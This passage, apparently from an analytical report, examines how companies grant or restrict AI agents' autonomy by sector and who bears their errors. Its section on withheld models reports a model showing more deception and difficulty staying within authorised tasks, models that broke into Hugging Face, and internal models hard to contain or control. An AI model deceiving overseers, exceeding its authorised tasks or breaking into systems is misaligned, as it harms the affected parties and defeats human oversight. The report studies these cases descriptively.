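Commonwealth Bank went much further within a year. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) describes a new platform that handles more than two million conversations a month. Information Age reports that by May 2026, the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten of its conversations without an employee. That figure doesn't measure how many customers got the right answer or gave up.

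The bank then cut hundreds of jobs at a contractor in South Africa. People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands* (2026) notes that contractors generally fall outside the consultation and redundancy rules that protect Australian employees. The bank also hired more than 140 people in its Australian contact centres that year. In 2025 it had reversed a decision to cut the jobs of 45 workers who could take it to a tribunal. The contractors had no such protection, although the chatbot had probably also improved by 2026.

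Coding agents have gained the most freedom. Anthropic now lets an automated check approve most of Claude Code's actions by default, and Cursor does the same for new users. Anthropic had some evidence for the change, since its check stopped many more dangerous commands than its human testers did.

Other companies, such as Replit and Amazon, kept their agents after well-publicised failures but tightened access to live systems. This can be sensible, since reducing the cost of the worst failure may be enough to make an agent profitable.

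Ivanova writes that McDonald's ended its trial of an AI system for taking drive-through orders after three years, during which the software once tried to add bacon to ice cream and gave another customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. Mistakes like these are embarrassing but cost little, and the customer usually notices them before paying. A company can tolerate many of them while it waits for the technology to improve.

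Competition may also keep agents in use. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives that Ivanova cites, 64 per cent said that fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the expected return. Sinch found that 98 per cent of companies were raising their AI investment in 2026, so nearly all of those that had withdrawn an agent were also spending more. Some of that money pays for safety. At 84 per cent of companies, engineers working on customer communications spent at least half their time on guardrails.

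### Models that developers held back

A developer can keep a model off the market, which protects every potential deployer. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

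This is the clearest case of a developer giving up sales because a model was unreliable. Under standard contracts, customers would have borne most of their own losses, so liability alone would have favoured release. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution, because its models had broken into Hugging Face that summer and another incident could have driven away customers or brought in regulators. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

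Axios reported later that month that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had reportedly found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

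A developer that uses a withheld model for its own research still gets much of the benefit. Its own systems are the first at risk, so it has a good reason to supervise the model, but a failure could still spread to outsiders, as happened at Hugging Face. Both companies also kept selling new models, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 about two weeks before the Axios report. Their decisions show that developers will sometimes reject a particular model, but they are much weaker evidence that developers will accept a long delay while rivals continue to release models.

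### Where agents work most freely

Agents seem to have the most freedom where errors are easiest to undo.

| Work | Undoing a typical error | Usual freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Easy under version control, harder in a live database | Long runs, with automated checks on risky actions |
| Customer service | A wrong answer is usually cheap to correct | Answers alone and passes on harder cases |
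| Finance | Hard once a payment has gone | Narrow tasks, with people overseeing riskier ones |
| Health | Sometimes impossible | Fixed steps, with people making the decisions |

The evidence is better for coding and customer service than for banking and health. KPMG (2026) describes banks strengthening human oversight as they expand their use of AI, and Commonwealth Bank's first voice bot looked up balances but did not move money. For health, the table relies on a single example, the insurance-approval agent in Pan and colleagues' study, which is little evidence about the whole sector.

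Sinch's figures don't show a clear link between the stakes in a sector and the share of companies that withdrew an agent. The two lowest shares were 66 per cent in technology and 69 per cent in financial services, compared with 75 per cent in healthcare and 85 per cent in professional services. Healthcare companies were the least likely to move a pilot into production, which could mean they screen out weak agents earlier. The survey covered only agents that communicate with customers, and a hospital's appointment bot has similar powers to a shop's delivery bot. The survey therefore can't show how hospitals treat an agent that could change a prescription.

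In McKinsey's survey, 11 per cent of respondents were scaling agents in knowledge management and 10 per cent in software engineering, compared with 3 per cent in manufacturing. This may be because mistakes in a factory are often expensive to reverse, but agents built on language models may also have less to do there. In coding, programmers can restore an earlier version and easily test the result, and models are unusually capable. Any of these could explain why coding agents have so much freedom.

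### Who bears the losses

Across sectors, deployers give agents more freedom where errors are reversible, but this pattern can't be used to test the prediction that deployers pay for reliability mainly where they bear the loss themselves. A deployer that paid for every loss would do the same, because reversible errors cost less in total. Ford's case is more relevant because Ford pays for its own recalls, and it hired the engineers when those costs had reached billions. Klarna also risked losing its own customers. Both cases fit the prediction, but the companies acted only after losses or complaints had built up.

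Data leaks were the leading reason for withdrawing an agent in Sinch's survey. Leaks harm customers directly, but privacy law and bad publicity can mean that the company suffers too. In France, 90 per cent of companies with live agents had withdrawn one, which Sinch attributes to enforcement by the French privacy regulator. The average across the three European countries in the sample, France, Britain and Germany, was 70 per cent. If similar shares of companies in each country had live agents, the average for Britain and Germany was about 61 per cent, although their privacy laws are much like France's.

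Stricter enforcement could explain the gap, since it would raise a French company's share of the loss from a leak. French agents might also leak more, or French companies might look harder for leaks. Withdrawals are in any case a poor measure of neglect, because a company can only withdraw an agent over a failure it knows about. None of these surveys collected data from customers on how often an agent had underpaid a refund or given them a wrong answer that nobody corrected, the losses that deployers have the least reason to look for.
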